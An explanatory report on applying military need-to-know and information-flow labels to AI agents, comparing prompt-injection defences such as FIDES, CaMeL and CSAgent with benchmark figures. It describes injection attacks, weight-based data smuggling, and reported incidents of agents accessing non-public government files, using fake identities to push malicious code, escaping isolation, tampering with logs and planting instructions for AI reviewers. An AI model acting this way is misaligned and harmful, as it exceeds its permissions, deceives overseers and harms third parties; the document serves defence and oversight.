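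Unlike the editor, a model often ignores the hidden instruction. When Kolluri and colleagues tested an agent without labels on simulated websites, injections diverted it in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and the site. Even 15 percent is not very reassuring, because an attacker can send many emails. At that rate, if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80 percent.

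### One task, step by step

Labels for agents usually have two parts. The integrity part records whether an outsider could have written the data, and the confidentiality part lists who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people on both lists may read it:

readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Adams asks an agent to compare the convoy plan with an email from the fuel supplier and to tell Colonel Cole about any conflict. Adams, Major Brooks and Cole may read the plan. The supplier sent the email to Adams and Cole.

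| Event | Integrity of the agent's context | Who may read what the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| Adams makes the request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The agent reads the convoy plan | Trusted | Adams, Brooks, Cole |
| The agent reads the supplier's email | Untrusted | Adams, Cole |

The agent now tries to send a message, and ordinary software outside the model checks the request against a policy. In tests by Costa and colleagues, the email policy allowed a message if all its recipients were permitted readers or if the context was still trusted. It also blocked messages containing untrusted links, which can carry data out when someone opens them. Under this policy, the agent can write to Cole but not to the supplier, so an instruction in the email to send back the plan will fail even if the agent follows it. The agent also cannot cancel a fuel order, because such actions always require a trusted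 context.

If Adams had asked the agent to send the plan to the supplier before it read any outside text, the check would have allowed it, on the assumption that a request made in a trusted context reflects what the user wants. The *-property has no exception for requests made in a trusted context.

The agent also cannot write to Brooks, who may read the plan but did not receive the email. In this problem, called label creep, the confidentiality list shrinks with each document, as designers of a secure database on Multics had feared, and a single outside email makes the context untrusted for the rest of the task. The loss of trust is worse for most office agents, because almost everything they read comes from someone else.

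### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed a system called FIDES to reduce label creep by keeping data out of the context. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a hidden variable. The planner, the model that decides what to do next, sees only the variable's name. If a user wants three emails forwarded to a colleague, the planner can call the mail tool, receive a variable name for the result and pass that name to the messaging tool. The emails reach the colleague without the planner reading them, so their contents can't change what the planner does.

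A model must read the text to summarize it. FIDES gives that job to an isolated model. This model has no tools, and its answer goes into another hidden variable. Instructions in an email might still cause the isolated model to write an empty summary, but they cannot make it send anything.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the contents of the data. A user might ask it to check the latest emails and, if one contains a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The planner can then query the isolated model and restrict the answer to "yes" or "no". The answer carries at most one bit, a limit like the one a guard imposes by requiring fixed formats. FIDES can include the type of answer in the label, so a policy can let the planner act on one untrusted bit but not on an untrusted sentence.

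The outsider still controls the answer, however. Anyone who can email the user can put a meeting on the calendar by asking for one.

If neither method is enough, the planner can open the variable and accept the more restrictive label for the rest of the task.

#### What the tests measured

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. They compared it with a basic agent that had no hidden variables. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model and no label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

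| Agent (GPT-4o) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hidden variables recovered some of the task completion lost to the checks. FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the basic agent with checks, and 16 points more with o1, a model better at reasoning. It did worse on travel tasks with GPT-4o because the policy let many travel tools run in an untrusted context, so the variables only gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

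The figure of zero attacks excludes three successes that AgentDojo recorded against FIDES, which Costa and colleagues set aside after examining them by hand. They also marked a type of data as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it, and a real operator has no such list. If the labels are right, the policy blocks these attacks by construction, so the test provides little evidence about how often people will get the labels wrong. The tested version also left out the restricted answers because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need them, so their value is still an untested design claim.

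FIDES tracks data that the agent copies, but not what an observer could infer from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues chose not to enforce noninterference, which would cover such inferences, because it would essentially stop an agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after using one that might read a secret.

#### Asking the user less often

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, later measured how often an agent has to ask a person for approval. Their basic agent asks before every action with significant consequences, as some commercial coding assistants do. The others ask only when an action fails a label check. Their own agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by giving the planner the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. The results below are for GPT-5 on AgentDojo.

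| Agent (GPT-5) | Tasks completed without approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten things to do. If the agent opens the email without endorsement, the agent's context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions. Endorsing the email replaces those ten approvals with one, but a user who overlooks a malicious eleventh item approves that too. SIGMA, the military message system, similarly let users approve a change of label.

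Prudentia does not let users lower the confidentiality of data in the same way. Users must approve each disclosure separately, because Kolluri and colleagues thought that whether to release private information depends too much on the situation for blanket permission.

The tests involved no real users. The researchers counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would approve the legitimate ones and stop the malicious ones. People who see many such requests tend to stop reading them, so a drop from 52 approvals to about seven may matter for security as well as convenience. But the benefit depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5 percent of tasks without approval, compared with 50.3 percent for FIDES.

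The extra steps also cost money. With GPT-4o, the average task is estimated to cost roughly 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic agent with labels, 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 3.9 to 6.3 cents for Prudentia, depending on the setting. These amounts are small compared with a clerk's wages, but they would add up for a company that runs millions of tasks.

In a separate, less favorable evaluation, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied FIDES's policy to AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, along with the benchmark's own defense. The agent completed 33.2 percent of tasks, and 0.6 percent of attacks succeeded. A different policy, based on where data came from, allowed 62.5 percent of tasks and 0.9 percent of attacks. Because the test used the standard agent, it is better evidence about FIDES's rules than about its hidden variables. The results suggest that simple rules about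 untrusted contexts block many harmless tasks for little extra security.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. A planner sees the user's request and writes a complete program before anyone shows it outside data. For Adams's request, the program might have four steps:

1. Read the convoy plan.
2. Find the supplier's latest email.
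3. Ask an isolated model whether the two conflict.
4. Send the answer to Cole.

An interpreter then runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before step 4, it checks whether Cole may read something derived from both the plan and the email. The email can affect the answer in step 3 but cannot add a fifth step.

CaMeL addresses label creep by labeling individual values, as Denning did with the variables in a program. Reading the email does not affect the label of an unrelated value, and the planner's context stays clean. However, CaMeL is less flexible than FIDES. A FIDES planner can open a variable and revise its plan, whereas CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what its tools return, so it is poorly suited to a request such as "do whatever is on my list for today".

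#### A rerun on banking tasks

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL with newer models on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, and compared it with their own agent, Randori. The last column counts only attack runs that finished.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
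| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 432 of 432 |

With only 16 tasks, the completion rates have margins of error of around 20 percentage points or more, but turning on the checks cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. Garby and colleagues cite a rerun on AgentDojo's Slack tasks that found a similar problem, with CaMeL completing 7 of 21.

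With the checks off, keeping the planner away from untrusted text still defeated 617 of 622 attacks, so the checks kept the agent from completing many tasks in order to stop only five more attacks. This may underestimate their value, since the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks and someone who had studied CaMeL could target its weak points. Two of the five successful attacks show one such weak point. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, so the planner wrote a program that would run whichever tool the file named. Although the program was fixed in advance, whoever wrote the file could choose the tool.

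#### Old leaks in a new interpreter

Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's interpreter has the same leak as Fenton's two-step program, because it raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. A variable with a public label can therefore reveal whether an account balance is high.

The loop that retries failed programs creates a second leak. It runs outside the interpreter, so CaMeL does not track the information it gets from each failure. Whether a check blocked the program can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal more. Twenty bits are enough to identify a balance below $1,048,576 (2^20) to the nearest dollar. An outsider would have difficulty exploiting either leak, since the planner writes its program before it sees untrusted text, but a careless or compromised planner could exploit them.

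One remedy is a small programming language in which every value and every conversation with a model carries a label. A proof in Lean, a system that checks mathematical proofs by computer, shows that all programs in the language satisfy a form of noninterference. Randori, which runs inside the language, first tests its program on simulated data and uses real accounts only when the program works, to avoid learning from real failures.

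Randori's planner is also allowed to endorse untrusted data, which explains much of its higher completion rate, but it must decide what to endorse before it sees the data. Both successful attacks on Randori used this permission. The user had asked it to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a false payment request. An attack of this kind also succeeded in tests of CaMeL. Labels can show that an outsider could have written the payment request, but not whether the request is genuine. Similarly, Clark and Wilson's rule for unconstrained data could not stop a clerk from typing the wrong customer's account number.

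### Labels on tools and assistants

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from least privilege and defines privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed to carry out the user's request. Because it is usually impossible to list that minimum in advance, the paper's system, SEAgent, uses mandatory rules instead. An administrator assigns fixed labels to agents, tools and databases. SEAgent records how information moves among them, compares each path with the rules, and can then allow a tool call, block it or ask the user. It also follows paths through several agents, which helps when an agent with few permissions persuades a more powerful one to act for it.

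SEAgent stopped every attack in its developers' tests and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. However, Ji and colleagues measured protection on two benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and usefulness on two others, so the results do not show that the same rules would stop the attacks and permit legitimate work in a single setting. This also limits the comparison with CaMeL, whose results look far worse. SEAgent assumes that agents exceed their privileges only when hostile input prompts them to, so it is not designed for a model that misbehaves without such input.

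*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) follows the military model most literally. The software modifies OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant, for hospitals, banks, defense contractors and similar users. Each of the software's labels contains a level, a set of compartments and a set of caveats, and the software applies the Bell-LaPadula rules to these labels. An organization can choose American government levels, levels for medical or financial data, or its own levels.

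Metere chose Bell-LaPadula over other models because he thinks disclosure is the main risk for these users. He also found its label comparisons easier to verify than more flexible rules. He left Biba's integrity levels for future work and considered Clark and Wilson's model too elaborate for a chat assistant, though it inspired a feature that reverses failed actions.

This choice leaves a gap, because prompt injection is primarily an attack on integrity. The Bell-LaPadula rules allow an assistant working at a high level to read a public web page, which could contain an instruction to delete files. The rules would stop the assistant from publishing secrets but not from following that instruction. Other parts of enclawed, such as a filter for suspicious phrases and a queue for human approval, have to handle such attacks.

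Metere also assumes a single user who is trusted at the organization's highest level. In military terms, this is closer to a dedicated computer than a multilevel one, and the labels mainly control what leaves the machine. The evidence for enclawed is 356 tests that come with the software, including 95 simulated attacks. These tests can show that the software does what its designer intended, but not how many tasks an assistant would complete under its rules.

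#### Where the check runs

The Anderson panel required that every access go through the reference monitor. Agents make this difficult because one tool call can start other programs. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that FIDES and CaMeL check calls inside the agent's loop and cannot monitor what happens after a call starts a separate process. If an agent runs a script, the label check covers the command but not the files that the script opens. ActPlane therefore tracks labels in the operating system, where the script's actions are visible.

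Systems also differ in which parts they trust. FIDES and CaMeL trust the planner and try to keep hostile text away from it. Fokou's Parallax assumes that an attacker already controls the model. The model runs in a separate process and can only propose actions, which an independent checker approves or refuses. To test this, Fokou skipped the model and sent 280 harmful requests straight to the checker. The checker blocked 98.9 percent of them with its default settings and all of them with its strictest. Fokou chose the cases himself, so the percentages may not carry over to other attacks, but the method is sensible because the result does not depend on the model's behavior.

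Researchers are also looking for ways to make labels less restrictive after a model has read something. One approach estimates which inputs influenced an answer and combines only their labels. *APPA* (2026), a paper on helping agents recover when a label blocks them, treats this as a useful addition to its own method, provided the estimate is sound. An estimate that misses an influence would give a secret too low a label.

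### When the secret is in the model

FIDES labels what goes into the model during a task and assumes that the model itself is public. It computes an answer's label from the conversation and the tool descriptions. If the model learned a secret in training and repeats it in a conversation with only public inputs, FIDES will label the secret public.

Models can reproduce parts of their training data. Metere lists large-scale extraction of such data among the documented security failures of generative AI.

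Suppose the headquarters with 40 users trains a model on all four of its collections: supply records, war plans, and the NUCLEAR and SIGNALS files. The file permissions are correct and the computer enforces them, so a supply clerk still cannot open a report on nuclear weapons. But the clerk can ask the model about the report's contents. The model answers from its weights without opening the report, so the computer does not check the report's permissions.

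Under the rule for combining labels, the weights' label must dominate the label of every document in the training data, because the weights derive from all of them. The model is therefore labeled "Top Secret, NUCLEAR, SIGNALS", and so is everything it writes, even a note about canteen hours. Only the two senior officers have the clearance and approvals to use it. Giving the other 38 people access would require the same extra clearances and approvals as putting all the data on one system-high computer.

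Training the model to refuse questions that a user is not entitled to ask would leave the headquarters' access decisions to the component that prompt injection can manipulate. Users can also try many times. If a reworded question gets past the refusals once in 1,000 attempts, someone who writes a program to ask 2,000 versions has about an 86 percent chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.999^2000).

The headquarters could also train a separate model for each group of users. It would need five, because the clerks, planners, weapons specialists, intercept analysts and senior officers all have different permissions. An organization with ten compartments at one level could need up to 2^10 = 1,024 models, one for each combination of compartments that somebody holds. None of these models would enforce need-to-know within a group. If the owner of a war plan limits it to three planners, the other nine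 might still learn about it from a model trained on the plan.

The most practical arrangement is probably to leave classified documents out of the training data and let the model read them during a task, with the user's permissions. File permissions and context labels then work as they do for any other agent. Access is also easier to end, because a document disappears from the model's context when the conversation closes, whereas a model trained on it may retain its contents. However, the model can use only the documents it finds for each question, so it may miss connections it would have learned from training on the whole collection.

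#### Moving a model between networks

The same rules determine how a model can move onto and off a classified network. A model trained only on public data can move up to a Secret or Top Secret network, even through a one-way link. Answering questions doesn't change its weights, so the conversations take the network's label while the weights remain unclassified. The danger in moving a model up is to integrity, as it was with viruses. If someone has trained a hidden behavior into the model, the staff who install it will struggle to find that behavior.

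If the agency later trains the model on its users' conversations, the weights take on the label of those conversations. Moving the model back to a lower network would then require downgrading it, and a reviewer at a guard has no good way to decide whether to do so. A convoy order fits on one screen, but a model may have billions of weights, and no one can tell by looking at them which secrets they contain. Someone could also use the weights to smuggle data. In a model with one billion weights, changing only the last bit of each would hide 125 megabytes, probably with little effect on the model's answers.

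## Restricting an AI agent as a partly trusted insider

An organization that connects an AI agent to its files can limit the risk in the same two ways that government agencies limit the risk from employees. It can test the agent before using it, much as a clearance investigation vets an employee. It can also apply need-to-know by giving the agent only the data and tools for one task and removing access afterward.

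A clearance makes an employee eligible to receive secrets, but the employee receives a particular secret only after establishing a need to know it. AI agents are often given access without this second step. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* that computer-use agents have permissions comparable to their users', which violates least privilege.

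### Why passing tests is not enough

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without doing anything harmful. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, because an agent that fails that often has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 1,000 (0.997^1000). At that rate, an agent doing 50 tasks a day would fail about once a week. This estimate assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones.

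An agent may also behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. The British government's AI Security Institute lists this as an important limitation of its own work. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, it called tests for misalignment, meaning behavior that an agent's developers did not intend, "still nascent".

Tests can miss behavior that takes longer to appear than the test lasts. Anthropic added a 24-hour review before it let its staff make wider use of agents based on its Claude Mythos Preview model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behavior appeared only after that review, in monitored internal use. The institute still wants testing before deployment, but it would rely more on live monitoring and repeated authorization.

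Even a perfect test of an agent's reliability would not establish what information the agent needs. An agent writing to a caterer, for example, has no use for a convoy plan.

### 50 tasks and 600 folders

Suppose an office has 600 folders and an agent that does 50 tasks a day, each needing three folders. Assume that when the agent fails, it leaks everything it can open or still has in its context.

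| Arrangement | Folders exposed by one failure | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Standing access to everything | 600 | 1, at the start |
| Access for one task, with a fresh context each time | 3 | 50 a day |
| One context for ten tasks, approved one by one | 3 in the first task, up to 30 in the tenth | 50 a day |
| One context for ten tasks, approved together | Up to 30 throughout | 5 a day |

The office may cancel the agent's permission for a folder after each task, but the text the agent has read stays in its context. Keeping that context between tasks therefore exposes more text, and it reduces the number of approvals only if someone approves ten tasks at once.

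At a failure rate of 0.3 percent, the agent fails 0.15 times a day on average. Standing access exposes an average of 90 folders a day (0.15 × 600), and per-task access exposes 0.45. To get the same reduction from testing alone, the developer would have to show a failure rate 200 times lower, which would take about 200,000 clean test tasks instead of 1,000.

The figure for per-task access assumes that failures are isolated. If the agent fails in every task and nobody notices, it can leak up to 150 folders by the end of the day.

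Fifty approvals a day at a minute each take 50 minutes, and three times as long if every folder has a different owner. But a user who asks the agent to compare two files has already named the files it needs, so software can treat the request as the approval. If users name the folders in 40 of the 50 requests, a person has to decide only the other ten.

### When the agent cannot say what it needs

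An agent often learns what information it needs only by working on the task. If Captain Adams asks why a fuel delivery was late, the agent may open the timetable, find a reference to a broken pump and then need the depot's repair log, which it could not have known to request at the start. The 9/11 Commission made the same objection to need-to-know for human analysts.

The agent could start with the timetable and request the log when it finds the reference to the pump. This works if such requests are rare and the person who decides on them can see what prompted them. The reference could be genuine, or an attacker could have written it to get the agent access to the repair files.

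#### Rules that depend on the task

Another option is to write rules in advance that depend on the user's goal. Gong and colleagues built CSAgent, a system that works this way. For example, deleting a file may be safe if the user named it, but if the user asked for a general cleanup, the rule may require a backup first.

While developers are building an application, CSAgent uses a language model to read the application's documentation or code, predict what users might want from each function and draft rules for each purpose, which the developers can correct. When someone later gives the agent a task, another model picks the matching purpose, and a service in the operating system checks each action against the rules for that purpose. The choice of purpose depends on the user's request and trusted settings, so an instruction hidden in an email should not change which rules apply.

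Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test FIDES and CaMeL. They compared CSAgent with an unprotected agent and with an agent whose rules a model wrote during the task.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 47.18% | 53.75% |
| Rules written during the task | 4.82% | 33.21% |
| CSAgent | 1.97% | 35.48% |

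CSAgent stopped nearly all the attacks but lost about a third of the useful work. On the Slack tasks, completion fell from 64.76 to 18.10 percent, largely because those tasks depend on text from sources that are untrusted under the rules. The test also ended a task at the first refusal, but a real user could approve the action and let the agent continue. That would recover some of the lost work but bring back the approvals CSAgent was meant to avoid.

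The paper's headline claim is that CSAgent blocks 99.36 percent of attacks. Gong and colleagues calculated this figure from the geometric mean of the attack success rates on three benchmarks, which gives more weight to the lowest rate. The ordinary average gives 98.9 percent. They also wrote the security tests for two of the benchmarks.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, think fixed rules are too rigid. They propose a separate "reasoning engine" that would adjust each answer to the person's role, purpose and situation. A senior manager who asked for a summary of a financial report would get the figures, while a junior analyst would get an overview without clients' names. This resembles the sanitization that military guards perform. Li and colleagues want the engine to be independent because prompt injection can manipulate the main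 model. But they also say that only an engine built into the agent could be fast and well informed enough for live conversation. It's unclear how such an engine could stay independent, and they report no experiments.

### Two incidents in 2026

#### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent read non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation with questions about Australia, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agent's task was to research public spending on medicine. It had internet access and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

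Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes OpenAI's later email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the site. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12 but did not email Services Australia until September 10. At a parliamentary inquiry, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

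Later accounts were worse than the first. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that in September the deputy prime minister called the agents' contact with three other government sites "entirely normal". One of these sites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Documents released in November show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the institute before it turned to the Medicare site. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state government sites.

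Need-to-know fits this incident only partly, because the military rule governs what an agency gives its own people. This agent took non-public files from someone else, and OpenAI had never granted access to them and had no authority to do so. A list of permitted websites would probably not have helped, because the task gave the agent a good reason to visit the Medicare site. A rule that allowed the agent only to read published pages might have stopped it, and so might giving it a downloaded copy of the public statistics.

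#### The 122 test runs

The second incident fits better. In July 2026 UK AISI tested seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to find a protected piece of data. Its *Incident Report* says that in ten of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the real internet against people or organizations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
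| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence that the attempt caused harm.

The conditions were unusually permissive. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and errors in some instructions made the task look impossible within the rules. Some agents broke the rules even with correct instructions, so these conditions do not fully explain the behavior. The runs were also not independent, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Nine runs in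 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere.

UK AISI allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. A local store of approved tools would have met that need and, as long as the isolation held, prevented all 19 actions. UK AISI also said that instructions to avoid such behavior had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. In military terms, it treated that training as a clearance and granted more access than the job required. However, it also wanted to measure what a capable attacker with internet access could do.

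UK AISI and Anthropic published further findings on October 23. Anthropic restarted the most serious run from one point in its transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). In UK AISI's own simulated replications, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person did not lower the attack rate (The Indian Express, *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

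Newer models attacked much less often. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the models recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the models did recognize it, they may not behave any better outside the test.

### Practices for limiting an agent

#### Expiring grants

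If an agent's permissions end when its task does, unused permissions don't accumulate. A later failure then exposes less, provided the office also clears the agent's context.

The 122 runs offer some evidence for making permissions expire. UK AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A permission that lapsed with each new model would have forced someone to reconsider it. UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. However, expiry may cut off access halfway through a long task.

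#### Compartments between cooperating agents

Ten agents with three folders each can reach 30 folders between them if they share what they read. Separating the agents limits this sharing and also stops one misled agent from misleading the rest.

Keeping agents separate is hard. In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an unauthorized message board. OpenAI acknowledged that the models had exploited weaknesses in their shared infrastructure.

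In UK AISI's tests, one agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task. Compartment rules therefore also have to cover any outside website that two agents can reach. These cases show how compartments fail, but they don't measure how much damage compartments prevent when they work.

#### A second approver for irreversible acts

Some actions, such as sending a payment or publishing code, are hard or impossible to undo. Requiring a second person to approve them applies separation of duty to agents and protects against mistakes as well as hostile instructions.

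The maintainer who refused the malicious code was in effect a second approver, and the refusal worked. But UK AISI wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The agent also tried to use fake accounts to invent supporters for itself, so a system must accept approvals only from people whose identities the agent cannot fake.

People approve requests carelessly when requests are frequent, so it makes sense to reserve the second approver for actions that need one. If five of the office's 50 daily tasks end in an irreversible act, the second approver gets five requests a day.

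#### Logs the agent cannot alter

A log doesn't prevent the first failure, but it lets people find out what happened and warn those affected. Software outside the agent's control should write the log. About one in five of the agents in the Hugging Face incident looked into tampering with their records, according to ITWeb, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that investigators examined contained faked tool calls. The log should therefore record what the tools did as well as what the agent reported.

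An agent's stated reasoning is not a reliable guide to what it does. When UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way, Mythos Preview's reasoning did not match its actions in 65 percent of the cases where it continued the sabotage.

Searching stored transcripts can uncover an AI agent's unauthorized access, but it can also miss incidents or find them late. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents in which the company's models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Logs also revealed the Medicare incident, but about two months late. OpenAI told the Australian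 inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents, and the company said it was spending over $500,000 a day on its review.

#### Renewed vetting after a model update

An update can change an agent's behavior while its name, job and permissions stay the same, so an old test result may not apply to the new version. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made the GPT-4o model noticeably more inclined to flatter users, and the company withdrew the update three days later, according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). The update had gone through the company's usual checks, so repeating the tests helps only if they cover the behavior that changed.

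Greater persistence can make an AI agent more dangerous. OpenAI told one model to report its results only on Slack, but the model got around its restrictions and posted them on a public website. Earlier models had failed to find a way out and given up on that part of the task, IT Brief New Zealand reported. An organization that had tested only the earlier models might have concluded that its restrictions worked.

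Updates can also improve behavior. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in a simulation of an earlier incident, both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, though still at "concerning rates". A sensible policy would cancel standing permissions at each update and restore them in stages while people watch how the new version behaves.

### Where the comparison with an insider fails

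A two-person rule is weaker when both approvers are copies of the same model, because copies share weaknesses that would differ between employees. If a model approves one harmful action in 1,000, and a second copy repeats 70 percent of those mistakes, both will approve seven harmful actions in 10,000. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve only one in a million. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the general point that several layers of AI safety protection help less if the same conditions defeat them all. Copies do not always act alike, and a few agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. Using another company's model as the checker may help, but Järviniemi and colleagues found behavior similar to Mythos 5's in models from several providers.

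Agents can also do damage faster than people can review it. An agent that copies one folder per second can copy all 600 in ten minutes, so a supervisor who checks the log every hour will usually be too late. In UK AISI's tests, the unsanctioned activity began on July 25 and set off an alert on July 28. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour, but an agent can do a great deal in that time. Limits that software enforces before each action therefore matter more for agents than for clerks.

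The third difference is that the text an agent reads can redirect it. A background investigation provides some evidence of how an officer will behave after reading a letter from the enemy. Testing an agent provides much less, because the next email it reads may contain an instruction that no tester tried. Systems that track labels can withdraw an agent's permissions once it has read untrusted text, though the agent can then do less.

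This also affects who can act as the second approver. Anthropic examined eight other runs in which Mythos 5 had exceeded its limits. In five of them, according to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 expected an AI system to review its code and tried to include instructions to influence the review. An AI reviewer has to read the work it judges, so the agent that produced the work can try to manipulate the reviewer through it. A person can also be deceived, but is much less likely to obey an instruction hidden in the code.
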